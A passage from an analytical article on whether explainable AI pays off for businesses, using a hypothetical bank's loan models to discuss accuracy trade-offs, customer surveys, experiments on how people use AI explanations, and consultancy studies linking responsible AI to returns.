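The cost also depends on scale. For a lender with 2,000 applications a year, losing half a point of accuracy means ten more errors and $20,000, which it could easily recover through simpler reviews. At the same cost per error, a card company with 50 million decisions would lose $500 million, so it would have a strong reason to keep the opaque model and spend part of that money on testing. In a hospital, the 500 errors might be missed cancers, so London's argument is much stronger there than in most offices.

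### Why language models are different

These comparisons all used tables of data, in which each column has a clear meaning. Language models process text, where a word's meaning depends on many of the words around it. "I have never missed a payment" and "I have missed every payment" share most of their words, so adding up a separate score for each word would be a poor way to tell them apart.

A bank that wants a model to draft letters or answer customers has no interpretable alternative of similar quality. A set of seven rules can estimate default risk fairly well but cannot write a useful reply to a complaint. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for generative AI. Rudin told AIhub that researchers have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because they do not yet know what interpretability would mean for such models. Buijsman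 sees some promise in methods that identify which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour, but changing those parts can have unexpected effects.

The performance-first view is therefore most persuasive for language models, since the bank must either rely on testing or do without them. The bank can still choose what to use them for. It could use a language model to read the income from an applicant's payslip, then use a scorecard to decide the loan. Staff can check the income figure against the payslip in seconds without knowing how the model read it. Rudin does not object to black boxes whose output people can verify this way.

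### When people have to check the model

In a reply to London, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but argues that explainability often leads to better outcomes because an AI system rarely makes an important decision alone. People have to decide when to follow it, and they often decide badly. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, while a control group without the AI got 55.5%. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

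The bank could face the same problem with its two models. Suppose loan officers review every decision and are better at judging when to overrule the readable model than the other one, because they can see how it reached its result.

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Right decisions that officers wrongly overrule | 1,900 (2%) | 945 (1%) |
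| Wrong decisions that officers correct | 1,000 (20%) | 1,650 (30%) |
| Errors after review | 5,900 | 4,795 |

The less accurate model now leads to 1,105 fewer errors. This difference depends entirely on the invented percentages, and experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations improve people's judgement. The table also shows that if nobody reviewed the decisions, the bank would do better with the opaque model, which makes 5,000 errors rather than 5,900. Even so, Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides in medicine, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, though not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Counting errors gives them all equal weight, and a human reviewer may be worth having to catch a rare disastrous one.

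Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes. An applicant can correct a wrong income figure without knowing how the model works, but needs to know the model's reasoning to dispute it. Developers also need to know why a model failed before they can fix the cause, and a system that people can correct may eventually become more accurate than one that was better at the start.

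Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results, nobody can object to it on the basis of outcomes. Some philosophers would object anyway, because they think people are entitled to reasons for decisions that affect their lives. Buijsman proposes keeping opaque AI but changing its role, so that people can explain the final decision without referring to it. At one health insurer, an AI system pays claims that score highly and employees examine the others without AI help, so every rejected customer can get reasons from the person who made the decision.

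The bank could copy this by letting its opaque model approve the safest 70,000 applications and sending the other 30,000 to loan officers. At half an hour each, these would take 15,000 hours, or the work of about eight full-time employees. Unlike paying an insurance claim, however, approving a loan can harm the customer by leaving them with debts they cannot repay, so the bank would sometimes have to explain its approvals too. The opaque model would also determine who gets a quick approval and who waits for an officer, so the bank should compare how often it sends each group of applicants to an officer. It can do this without being able to explain the model.

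## Whether customers want explanations and reward them

In BCG's 2021 survey, 20% of respondents named customer expectations as their main reason for pursuing responsible AI. Researchers can check whether customers have these expectations by studying them directly. But an expectation matters commercially only if it changes what customers do. A loan applicant may believe that banks should explain their decisions and still borrow from whichever bank offers the lowest rate.

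### What people tell surveys

In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether products and services using AI "should have to disclose that use", and Stanford HAI reports that 79% agreed. Respondents didn't have to give up anything to agree, and the question was only about disclosing the use of AI. A bank could comply by printing "we use automated scoring" on every letter, without giving any reason for a refusal.

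*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). It found that 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and the rest were neutral. People had more confidence in AI's technical ability (65%) than in its safety and ethics (52%).

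Distrust does not stop people from using AI, however. The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust account for only about 23% of the differences in use. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who use AI successfully come to trust it. In the 17 countries surveyed in both years, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024, while AI use grew quickly.

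### Explanations against accuracy

Neither of those questions mentioned explanations. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked about them directly in seven studies with 2,475 people, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants read about uses of AI, from parole reviews to organising photos, and rated how important it was that people could understand the AI's decisions. In nationally representative samples, the average rating was 3.70 out of 5 in the United States and 3.68 in the United Kingdom, where 3 meant "moderately important". Ratings were higher when the stakes were high and when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage.

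The researchers then asked 1,344 Americans to trade accuracy against explainability. One end of a slider represented a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain, and the other a fully explainable AI that was not at all accurate. On average, participants leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, although high stakes had also made them rate explanations as more important. The lean was small compared with the spread of the answers (about a quarter of a standard deviation), so many participants probably leaned towards explainability.

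This slider is a poor guide to the bank's choice between two loan models. Nobody wants a model that is always wrong, however clear its explanations, but the bank's readable model was only half a percentage point less accurate than its opaque one. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they described accuracy to participants in terms of mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. Their results suggest that the public would not accept a much less accurate model to get explanations, but they don't establish that people would object to losing half a point of accuracy.

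People may also judge differently after longer thought. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who spent five days comparing three AI systems before voting. The jurors favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios. In two scenarios outside healthcare, they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more, partly because people could learn from an explanation and improve their future prospects. A refused borrower could benefit in the same way. However, 36 jurors are too few to represent the public's views precisely.

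### What applicants choose

In conjoint analysis, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, and researchers use those choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used this method with 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems that might assess them.

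| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of job seekers choosing it |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human assessment from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
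| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

An increase of 12.8 points means job seekers chose systems with an explanation about 56% of the time and systems without one about 44%. The explanation mattered, but less than half as much as the large cut in errors.

Applicants also valued an explanation about the same whether the system made few errors or many. If they wanted explanations mainly to catch errors, they should have valued them more when errors were common. Wang and colleagues found the same for appeals, and suggest that applicants may value fair procedures partly as a sign of respect. Applicants might also doubt that an appeal to a company with a bad system would achieve much.

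Applicants placed a low value on the bias audit, which they could not act on, and gave more weight to features they could use themselves. This is awkward for executives who rely on assurance, because an independent audit is among the best evidence a chief risk officer can get.

The experiment probably overstates how much customers value real explanations. The choices were hypothetical, every feature was free, and participants could interpret "meaningful explanation" however they liked. A real letter with two lines about debts and credit history may disappoint them.

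Averages can also hide large differences between customers. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants imagined getting medical treatment, applying for a bank loan or taking a course, and chose between AI systems that each displayed four of 11 ethical principles. Transparency, which included explainability, came third overall, behind privacy and fairness. For the bank loan, fairness came first.

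The published estimates imply that replacing solidarity, the least valued principle, with transparency would raise a system's share of choices from 50% to about 54%. The share would rise to about 60% among the 32% of participants who cared about most of the principles. People in the loan scenario were more likely to belong to this group. The largest group, 47% of participants, had no measurable preference for transparency.

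Members of this largest group did care slightly about whether somebody was responsible for the system, so Carroll and colleagues think they leave ethics to regulators. But anyone who clicked at random would probably have ended up in the same group, so the true share of indifferent customers may be smaller.

Customers also prefer some kinds of explanation to others. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) compared counterfactual explanations with ranked lists of the factors behind a decision. They asked 216 Americans in one study and 960 in another which explanation a fictional consumer would prefer.

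When the bank had approved the loan, participants favoured the lists. After a refusal, they had no clear preference between the formats, presumably because knowing what would have changed the result is more useful to someone who did not get the loan. In most cases participants preferred six factors to three, and for loans they preferred specific details to broad categories. This suggests they would prefer "you missed a card payment in March" to "credit history".

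These results suggest that a refusal letter could give the main reasons and say what would change the decision. The results cannot show how many customers want such a letter, because participants always had to choose between two explanations. Participants were also guessing on someone else's behalf, a limitation Ramon and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether people will pay

Evidence on willingness to pay is less encouraging for companies that hope to sell explainability. *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022) reports a conjoint study in which more than 1,000 Germans evaluated personal AI assistants. Participants valued explainable assistants, but minor costs cancelled out the added value. The study predates ChatGPT, and planning someone's day involves lower stakes than deciding on a loan.

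Customers might also reward transparency by sharing more data. In *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people a fictional sleep app and told them that a human expert, a transparent AI or a black-box AI would process their information. Willingness to share it did not differ significantly between the three groups. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it provides no evidence that calling an AI transparent makes customers noticeably more willing to share data.

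People do pay for some kinds of protection. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a privacy label that guaranteed their data would not leak, and the average bid was close to the optimal amount under economic theory. The label prevented a loss, while customers usually get an explanation after they have suffered one. The paper notes that few real labels can offer such a complete guarantee.

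### Telling people that AI was used

A company can disclose that it used an automated system ("An automated system assessed your application") without explaining the decision ("Your debts are too high for your income"), or explain the decision without disclosing the system. Customers may react quite differently to disclosures and explanations.

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The University of Arizona's account of the research, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), gives examples in which trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors whose fund disclosed AI in its advertisements, and by 20% among clients whose graphic designers disclosed using it.

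Trust still fell when the discloser said that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference, according to a summary from OBHDP (2025), the journal that published the work. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning that people think some work should be done by humans. If they are right, a bank that uses a loan model may lose less trust than a financial adviser who turns out to be using a chatbot, because many borrowers already expect a computer to score them.

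Hiding the use of AI also has risks. Ober reports that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. Long et al., in *Disclosure Dilemma*, found that learning late that AI had written a health message damaged the source's credibility more than early disclosure did.

This doesn't automatically make honesty the more profitable choice. Suppose disclosure costs a company 18 points of trust and exposure costs it 30. Ignoring any legal penalties, hiding AI use would cost less on average as long as the chance of exposure was below 60%:

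$$p \times 30 < 18 \quad\text{when}\quad p < 0.6$$

A company that expects no consequences from secrecy therefore has little commercial reason to disclose, so the law may have to require disclosure, as the EU's chatbot rules do.

Customers may want information that makes them trust a company less. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to see more. Not every disclosure lowered trust, but the paper describes a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust in the article.

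Explanations can also drive customers away, depending on what they reveal. *That is (Data) Exploitation!* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2025) examines prices that an algorithm sets for each customer from personal information such as age and search history. In five studies with 1,675 people, some saw only a notice that AI had set the price, while others also saw what information it had used. The explanation lowered their intention to buy because they felt the company was exploiting their data. Participants had a real incentive to report this intention truthfully, which makes the result stronger evidence than a purely hypothetical choice.

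A lender that charges more to people who seem unlikely to compare offers would also have a commercial reason to keep quiet about its pricing, whatever its executives say in surveys about customer expectations.

### Companies as customers

Businesses that buy AI have different reasons for wanting explanations, because they often have to explain the results to someone else. Suppose the bank buys its loan model from a software company. If the model cannot provide the accurate reasons that US law requires for a refusal, the bank cannot lawfully use it to turn people down. The bank therefore has good reason to make explanations a condition of the purchase, even if no applicant would pay for one.

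The bank could ask for this in a procurement questionnaire and write it into the contract. Useful terms would require the supplier to give the reasons for each score, share test results for different groups of applicants, give notice before changing the model, and help the bank answer regulators. The bank could also require certification to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, but an applicant would not learn why the bank refused a loan from a certificate for the supplier's management system.

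Even so, business buyers may not put explainability first. The finance professionals in the study by Evite and colleagues wanted accuracy and compliance before ease of understanding. For a lender, however, compliance includes giving reasons for its decisions, so a supplier that treats explanations as optional could fail on compliance.

Suppliers can also recover the cost of explanations more easily when they sell to businesses, because each contract is worth more. If a supplier charges each bank $500,000 a year, spending $1 million a year on documentation and explanation tools pays for itself once it wins or keeps two contracts. A company that sells a $5 app would need 200,000 extra sales to cover the same cost. But the supplier gains nothing from this spending if buyers accept a vague answer on the questionnaire, or if its competitors' models are just as well documented.

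### When an explanation is worth giving

Among consumers, a company has the strongest commercial reason to explain a decision when it has refused someone something important and they might come back. People care more about explanations when the stakes are high, and a refused applicant can act on one. An applicant who learns that paying off £2,000 of debt would change the result may do so and reapply. An approved borrower has less use for an explanation, and someone comparing cheap apps probably won't pay extra for one.

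Suppose the bank refuses 20,000 applicants a year and already gives the legally required reasons. Accurately explaining what would change each decision adds $3 per letter, or $60,000 a year. If a successful loan earns the bank $500, it needs 120 more of the refused applicants, or 0.6%, to return, qualify and repay to cover that cost.

The bank could test this by sending the fuller letter to a random half of refused applicants and counting how many from each half return within a year and get a loan. It should also count complaints and closed accounts, because a clear explanation may convince some customers that the bank has treated them unfairly.

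## Whether explanations are used and improve decisions

Managers who want explainable models but don't inspect them themselves depend on others to use the explanations. At the bank, an explanation should help a loan officer notice when the model has misjudged an applicant. The chief risk officer gains little assurance from explanation software if loan officers never open it, and the software can do harm if a convincing explanation persuades them to accept the model's mistake. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

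### Who chooses to see an explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Harvard Business School economist Chan (2026) had 2,512 people recruited online act as loan officers for a private lender. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that they reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 from unemployed people who needed to cover living expenses. An AI system put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both.

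The loans were real, and any participant's answer could decide what two borrowers received. Chan paid one group a fixed bonus of $0.50 and offered the other a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it. The 80% figure is probably based on fewer people, because Chan (2025) planned in the study's preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, to let only about a quarter of participants decide whether to see the prediction.

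Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The gap was about ten percentage points in one condition that drew attention to checking for unfairness.

Suppose the riskier borrower is a Black woman. A participant who sees only the score can fund the other borrower and treat the choice as financial. If an explanation shows that the model raised her risk because of her race and gender, the participant must either discriminate knowingly or approve both loans and risk the bonus. The participant can avoid this dilemma by skipping the explanation, and Chan considers the results consistent with such wilful ignorance.

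Saving time doesn't easily explain the gap between the two pay groups, even if people who cared about repayment already had the number they needed and saw no point in reading further. Chan showed some participants whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even, instead of the borrower's race and gender. For them, reading the explanation took just as much effort but could no longer reveal discrimination, and the gap almost vanished.

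Still, the bonus accounts for only part of the avoidance. About 55% of participants skipped the explanation, and the bonus made a difference of roughly nine percentage points. Many of the others who skipped it probably weren't interested.

When an explanation showed that race and gender had contributed to the higher risk score, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Most participants still followed the AI, but an explanation that changes one decision in 14 could matter a good deal to a bank with 200,000 applications a year.

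Chan also let participants reduce another person's bonus, at a charge of one cent for every dollar deducted. They deducted 13.3% of the earnings of people who had accepted biased recommendations when those people's own pay depended on repayment. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether the AI was biased. A bank may therefore look worse than its executives expect if it offers explanations and its records show that nobody opened them.

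The participants were not professional loan officers, and a dollar is a small bonus. Chan's explanations could also mention race and gender directly, while a real lender's model is more likely to contain a proxy for them, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. Loan officers may feel less need to avoid explanations that show only a proxy, but they may also fail to recognise the discrimination. Even so, a bank that pays its loan officers a bonus when loans are repaid, and makes them click a button to see explanations, should expect many of them not to click it. The bank could display the explanations automatically, or have someone who doesn't receive that bonus read them.

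### When an explanation is worth paying for

People also pass up useful explanations for reasons other than fairness. In another experiment, Chan removed fairness from the task and paid people to predict whether a past borrower had repaid. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason.

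Participants then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. Most people would have guessed that the borrower had lost a job, which is a worse sign. With this information, participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation, although it had become more useful to them.

For example, if a repaid loan again earns the bank $500 and a default costs it $8,000, lending is worthwhile only when the chance of default is below about 6%. The invented figures below show how likely a "high-risk" applicant is to default.

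| Why the model labelled the applicant high risk | If the applicant lost a job | If the applicant was studying |
|---|---|---|
| The employment gap | 20% | 2% |
| Something else, such as debts | 30% | 30% |

A loan officer who assumes that the applicant lost a job will refuse the loan whatever the explanation reveals, so the explanation is worth nothing. An officer who knows about the certificate but has no explanation should also refuse, because the risk averages 16% if both reasons are equally likely. With both pieces of information, the officer can safely lend in the half of cases where the gap caused the label. The explanation is then worth

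$$0.5 \times (0.98 \times \$500 - 0.02 \times \$8{,}000) = \$165$$

per applicant. Participants may have thought that knowing more about the gap left them with less to learn from the AI. When Chan guided people through the logic, the amount they would pay rose by 23.7%, so the mistake seems fairly easy to correct.

The bank officers who know most about an applicant could therefore be the least inclined to look at an explanation, even though they would benefit most from it. Training could help, as could software that opens the explanation whenever an officer adds new facts to the file.

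### What written reasons do to busy reviewers

Language models can write a paragraph of reasons for any recommendation, which is much easier to read than a SHAP chart. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reasons help people judge proposals. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose.

In the study, 228 people screened 48 of the 531 entries to a 2024 competition on fair access to health care, deciding which should go through to the next round. Of the participants, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and 156 were students or recent graduates. Each person worked in two of three conditions: without AI recommendations, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. They had two and a half minutes per entry, on a timer.

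MIT Solve's screeners use five criteria. They regard three as factual, such as whether the project has at least a prototype. The other two are matters of judgement, such as whether the entry is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's, including when they could not see its recommendation.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
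|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 points, and adding a rationale raised it by only two more. The rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of judgement. It added about 12 points in those cases, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

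The evidence suggests that many of GPT-4's rejections were wrong, so those 12 points may not be an improvement. In the original paper, outside judges gave higher ratings to the entries chosen by people who saw only the recommendation than to those chosen by people who also saw a rationale. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), found that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but that the rationales brought no further improvement.

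*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in a more recent version, the rationales substantially increased false negatives, which are entries that people rejected but an expert panel thought should advance. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that the rationales reduced false positives, the weak entries that people let through. If GPT-4 wrongly rejected 100 good entries on matters of judgement, and people followed it at the average rates in the table, they would reject 44 of them when shown only the recommendation and 56 when also shown the rationale.

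Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. A false negative may eliminate the best entry in a competition for new ideas. In the loan example, the bank would break even if it wrongly refused 16 good borrowers for every default it avoided. A rationale that made officers more cautious might therefore increase the bank's profit but lead it to treat applicants worse, so the bank should not judge its explanations by profit alone.

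The experiment suited persuasive writing fairly well. People had little time, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The researchers also set its pass mark high enough to reject more than half of the entries, so it disagreed with lenient human screeners more often than a bank's loan model might disagree with loan officers. Wright calls all 228 evaluators experienced, but 113 were undergraduates on a business course. This matters less than it seems, because the experts responded in much the same way.

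When GPT-4 gave written reasons for rejecting an entry on factual grounds, people who made more mouse clicks on the entry were more likely to overrule the rejection. They could look for the prototype and see that it existed, whereas a claim that an entry is "not good enough" is harder to check. This doesn't prove that checking caused the disagreement, since people who already disagreed may have gone looking for support.

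This fits an older argument from the researcher Helena Vasconcelos that people are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task (quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*). In an earlier reading experiment, checking the AI's explanation was as hard as answering the question, and people accepted the AI's answer. At the bank, "Income of £3,000 on the payslip" would meet this condition, but "weak overall profile" would not.

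In a 2026 study by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimate of how likely it was to be right. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the researchers revised the paper in August. The percentages did not change, but the differences between the kinds of help fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers now conclude in the abstract that no single kind works everywhere. The original result may still be right, but it isn't strong enough evidence for a manager to remove explanations.

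### Why two correct explanations can disagree

These experiments examine how people use an explanation, not whether it is correct. With post-hoc methods, more than one explanation can be correct at once.

Suppose the bank's model gives anyone with high debts, a short credit history, or both a 14% risk of default, and everyone else 6%.

| Change to the application | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
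| Normal debts | 14% |
| Normal credit history | 14% |
| Both | 6% |

Starting from 6%, whichever of debts and credit history is added first contributes eight percentage points, and the other contributes nothing. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each input four points. A test that changes one input at a time gives each zero. A counterfactual explanation shows that the applicant has to fix both.

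All three describe the same model correctly, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what to do. They could also confuse an auditor, who might check the SHAP chart by lowering only the debts, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the chart was false. Auditors should therefore change the named inputs together as well as separately.

SHAP can also give different explanations of the same prediction. A model's 20 inputs can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so software often estimates the average from a random sample of those orders. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a lender that runs SHAP twice on the same application, with a different random starting point each time, and gets two different sets of important inputs. The lender can reduce this problem by using a larger sample and reporting only the reasons that persist across repeated runs.

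Other explanations are false. In another example from the same paper, the explanation cites stable employment, which the model does not use. When several explanations are correct, a company can pick the one that suits it. It might tell a woman that a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan would have changed the result, but not that being a man would also have changed it.

Chan's results suggest that a bank's explanations might hide discrimination without anyone at the bank lying. Staff who would rather not know about discrimination could choose an explanation method that doesn't reveal it. The bank can make this harder by fixing its method in advance and having someone outside the lending department choose which inputs to test.

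### Whether a language model's reasons are its real ones

A further weakness of a language model's rationale is that the model generates it in the same way as any other text. In the screening experiment, GPT-4 wrote step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation, then the percentage likelihood that the entry met the criterion. Each word depended partly on the words before it, so the reasoning influenced the percentage. But Lane and colleagues caution that the reasoning was not a trace of how the model reached its decision, and that a second run could produce a different score and different reasons.

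At the bank, a language model's output might depend on an applicant's address while its rationale mentions only debts. The rationale could be accurate about the debts and still omit the factor that changed the output.

Language models' explanations can still be related to real evidence in the text. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared these explanations with simple, readable classifiers on three text-sorting tasks, one of which used film reviews. The classifiers showed which words counted for or against each answer. The language models' explanations tended to cite words that supported the correct answer when the models were right, and more words that pointed away from it when they were wrong.

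A reviewer can confirm that the facts in an explanation are accurate and still accept a wrong answer. For example, if a model misclassifies a favourable film review as hostile, its explanation may quote the word "dull", which does appear in the review. A loan officer who checks only the facts in a rationale could make the same mistake, and also needs to look for facts that the rationale omits.

The auditor can also test a language model's explanation by changing the inputs it names, but should run the original and changed versions perhaps 20 times each, because the model's answer may vary even when the inputs don't. Suppose the stated reason for rejecting an application is an employment gap. If the model rejects the original 18 times and a copy without the gap 17 times, the gap probably isn't the main reason.

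### Whether human oversight can replace explainability

When *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG surveyed a panel of 30 AI experts in 2025, 23 of them (77%) disagreed or strongly disagreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. The question matters because, if explanations are this unreliable, a company might prefer to rely on competent people to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability* reproduces the resulting article, to which the organisation's co-director contributed as a panellist.

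The majority, including Linda Leopold of H&M Group, argued that effective oversight relies on explainability. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that people who cannot see why a system reached its conclusion become a "rubber stamp". Others thought that people affected by a decision deserve reasons, however well somebody supervises the system.

Several panellists doubted that explanations are always available. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that the systems have become about as complex as the human brain. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said that oversight does not remove the need for explainability, but companies have to rely on oversight and expertise where explanation is impossible. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered wanted companies to specify what needs explaining, to whom and why.

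The screening experiment complicates the majority's view. People who saw GPT-4's recommendations without reasons often followed them, as Gupta would expect, but adding reasons did not make people more independent, and on matters of judgement it made them less independent. GPT-4's rationales were not reliable accounts of its decisions, and the panel presumably had better explanations in mind, but a company that buys explainability today may get something closer to what GPT-4 produced.

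More reliable AI systems can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to supervise them, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. For example, a loan officer who reviews 20 decisions a day will see an average of one error a day if the model is wrong 5% of the time. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the officer will see an error about once every 50 working days and may stop looking for them.

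Oversight can replace an explanation when a person can check the output directly, such as an income figure taken from a payslip, but it is a poor replacement when nobody will know for years whether the decision was right. For those decisions, the panel's organisers recommend that systems present evidence for and against a result, keep detailed logs, and let the company compare rejection rates in use with those in testing, which a chief risk officer can do without reading explanations.

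### Debugging, audit and appeal

Explanations are most useful to people who have a reason to question them and a way to check them. Developers usually have both. If a SHAP chart suggests that the loan model treats missed payments as a good sign, a developer can find out whether it does by changing that input and looking at the training data. A false lead wastes an afternoon, but no applicant loses a loan because of it. The evidence for this use comes mostly from engineers' experience, and neither Chan nor Lane and colleagues tested it.

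Auditors can also use explanations well, provided their pay does not depend on the loans. Unlike Chan's participants, who could decline to look at the explanations, auditors would examine them as part of their job. Altiorem lists auditor access among the remedies that follow from Chan's findings. Auditors should still compare outcomes across groups.

An explanation is valuable to applicants because they know things the bank doesn't. Someone who learns that an employment gap counted against them can send in the certificate they earned during it. Chan's experiment on the employment gap also combined an explanation with private information, but here the applicant has a strong motive to use both. An appeal can work only if the explanation names the real reason and the person who hears the appeal can change the decision.

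The evidence is weakest for the kind of explanation that software companies find easiest to sell, a fluent paragraph beside every recommendation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* lists wider acceptance of AI among the purposes of explanation, and the screening experiment suggests that written reasons can increase acceptance even when people would do better to disagree with the AI. Some of the screeners in that experiment suggested recording their own opinion before seeing the AI's. This would take more time, but the bank would know when an officer had changed their mind.

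Before adopting written explanations, a bank can test whether they help loan officers catch errors. It could take 400 old applications, plant an error in each, such as an income of £3,000 instead of £30,000, and mix them with a larger number of correct ones. Loan officers would see explanations for a random half. If they caught 60 of 200 errors without explanations and 80 of 200 with them, the detection rate would rise from 30% to 40%, an increase of 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about nine points either way.

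The bank would also need to count how often officers overruled the model when it was right. If 5% of real applications contained such errors, catching 40% of them instead of 30% would prevent five mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. Wrongly overruling 1% more of the correct decisions would add nine or ten mistakes.

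## Whether responsible AI raises financial returns

A bank can find out fairly quickly whether explanations help its loan officers catch errors, but it is much harder to tell whether responsible AI as a whole makes the bank more profitable, because profits also depend on interest rates, competitors and hundreds of other decisions. Several consultancies report that companies with stronger responsible AI programmes earn more from AI. The link appears often enough that it is probably not chance, but the programmes may not cause the higher returns.

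### Surveys that link responsible AI to returns

Mills and colleagues found in 2022 that companies with mature responsible AI programmes, 16% of the total, were more likely than the rest to report better products (50% against 19%), brand differentiation (48% against 14%) and faster innovation (43% against 17%). None of these answers measured profit, and some of the difference was inevitable because a company that has barely started a programme cannot credit it with much.

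McKinsey's 2026 trust survey comes closer to measuring profit. Companies that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI were "far more likely" to report large benefits from AI, including an effect on EBIT of more than 5%. McKinsey first calls this an association, then concludes that the investment is "a key enabler of sustained value creation", but the survey supports only the association.

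PwC found a similar link in its 2026 survey of chief executives. Those whose companies had strong "AI foundations" were three times as likely to report meaningful financial returns, according to ITPro's *CEOs are fed up with poor returns on investment from AI*. These foundations included responsible AI frameworks, but also technology that lets a company use AI throughout the business, which could raise returns on its own.

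The IBM Institute for Business Value found that companies that put 10% or more of their AI spending into ethics reported 30% higher operating profit from AI, averaged over two years, than those that put in 5% or less. The 30% is a relative difference, like the one between 6% and 7.8%. IBM plots the underlying changes in profit on a scale that ends at 9%, so the gap is at most about two percentage points.

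*Want ROI from AI?*, a PwC study of 1,217 companies, reports the most dramatic difference. The 20% of companies with the best AI practices had 7.2 times the "AI-driven performance" of the rest. PwC's index of those practices covers 60 areas, and responsible AI is a small part of it. The multiple also depends on PwC's choice to measure each company's gains in percentage points above or below its industry median. The top 20% averaged 15.7 points above the median and the others 2.2. If the median company had gained 10 points from AI, the two groups would have gained 25.7 and 12.2 points, so the top 20% would have gained about twice as much as the rest.

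### How much companies earn from AI

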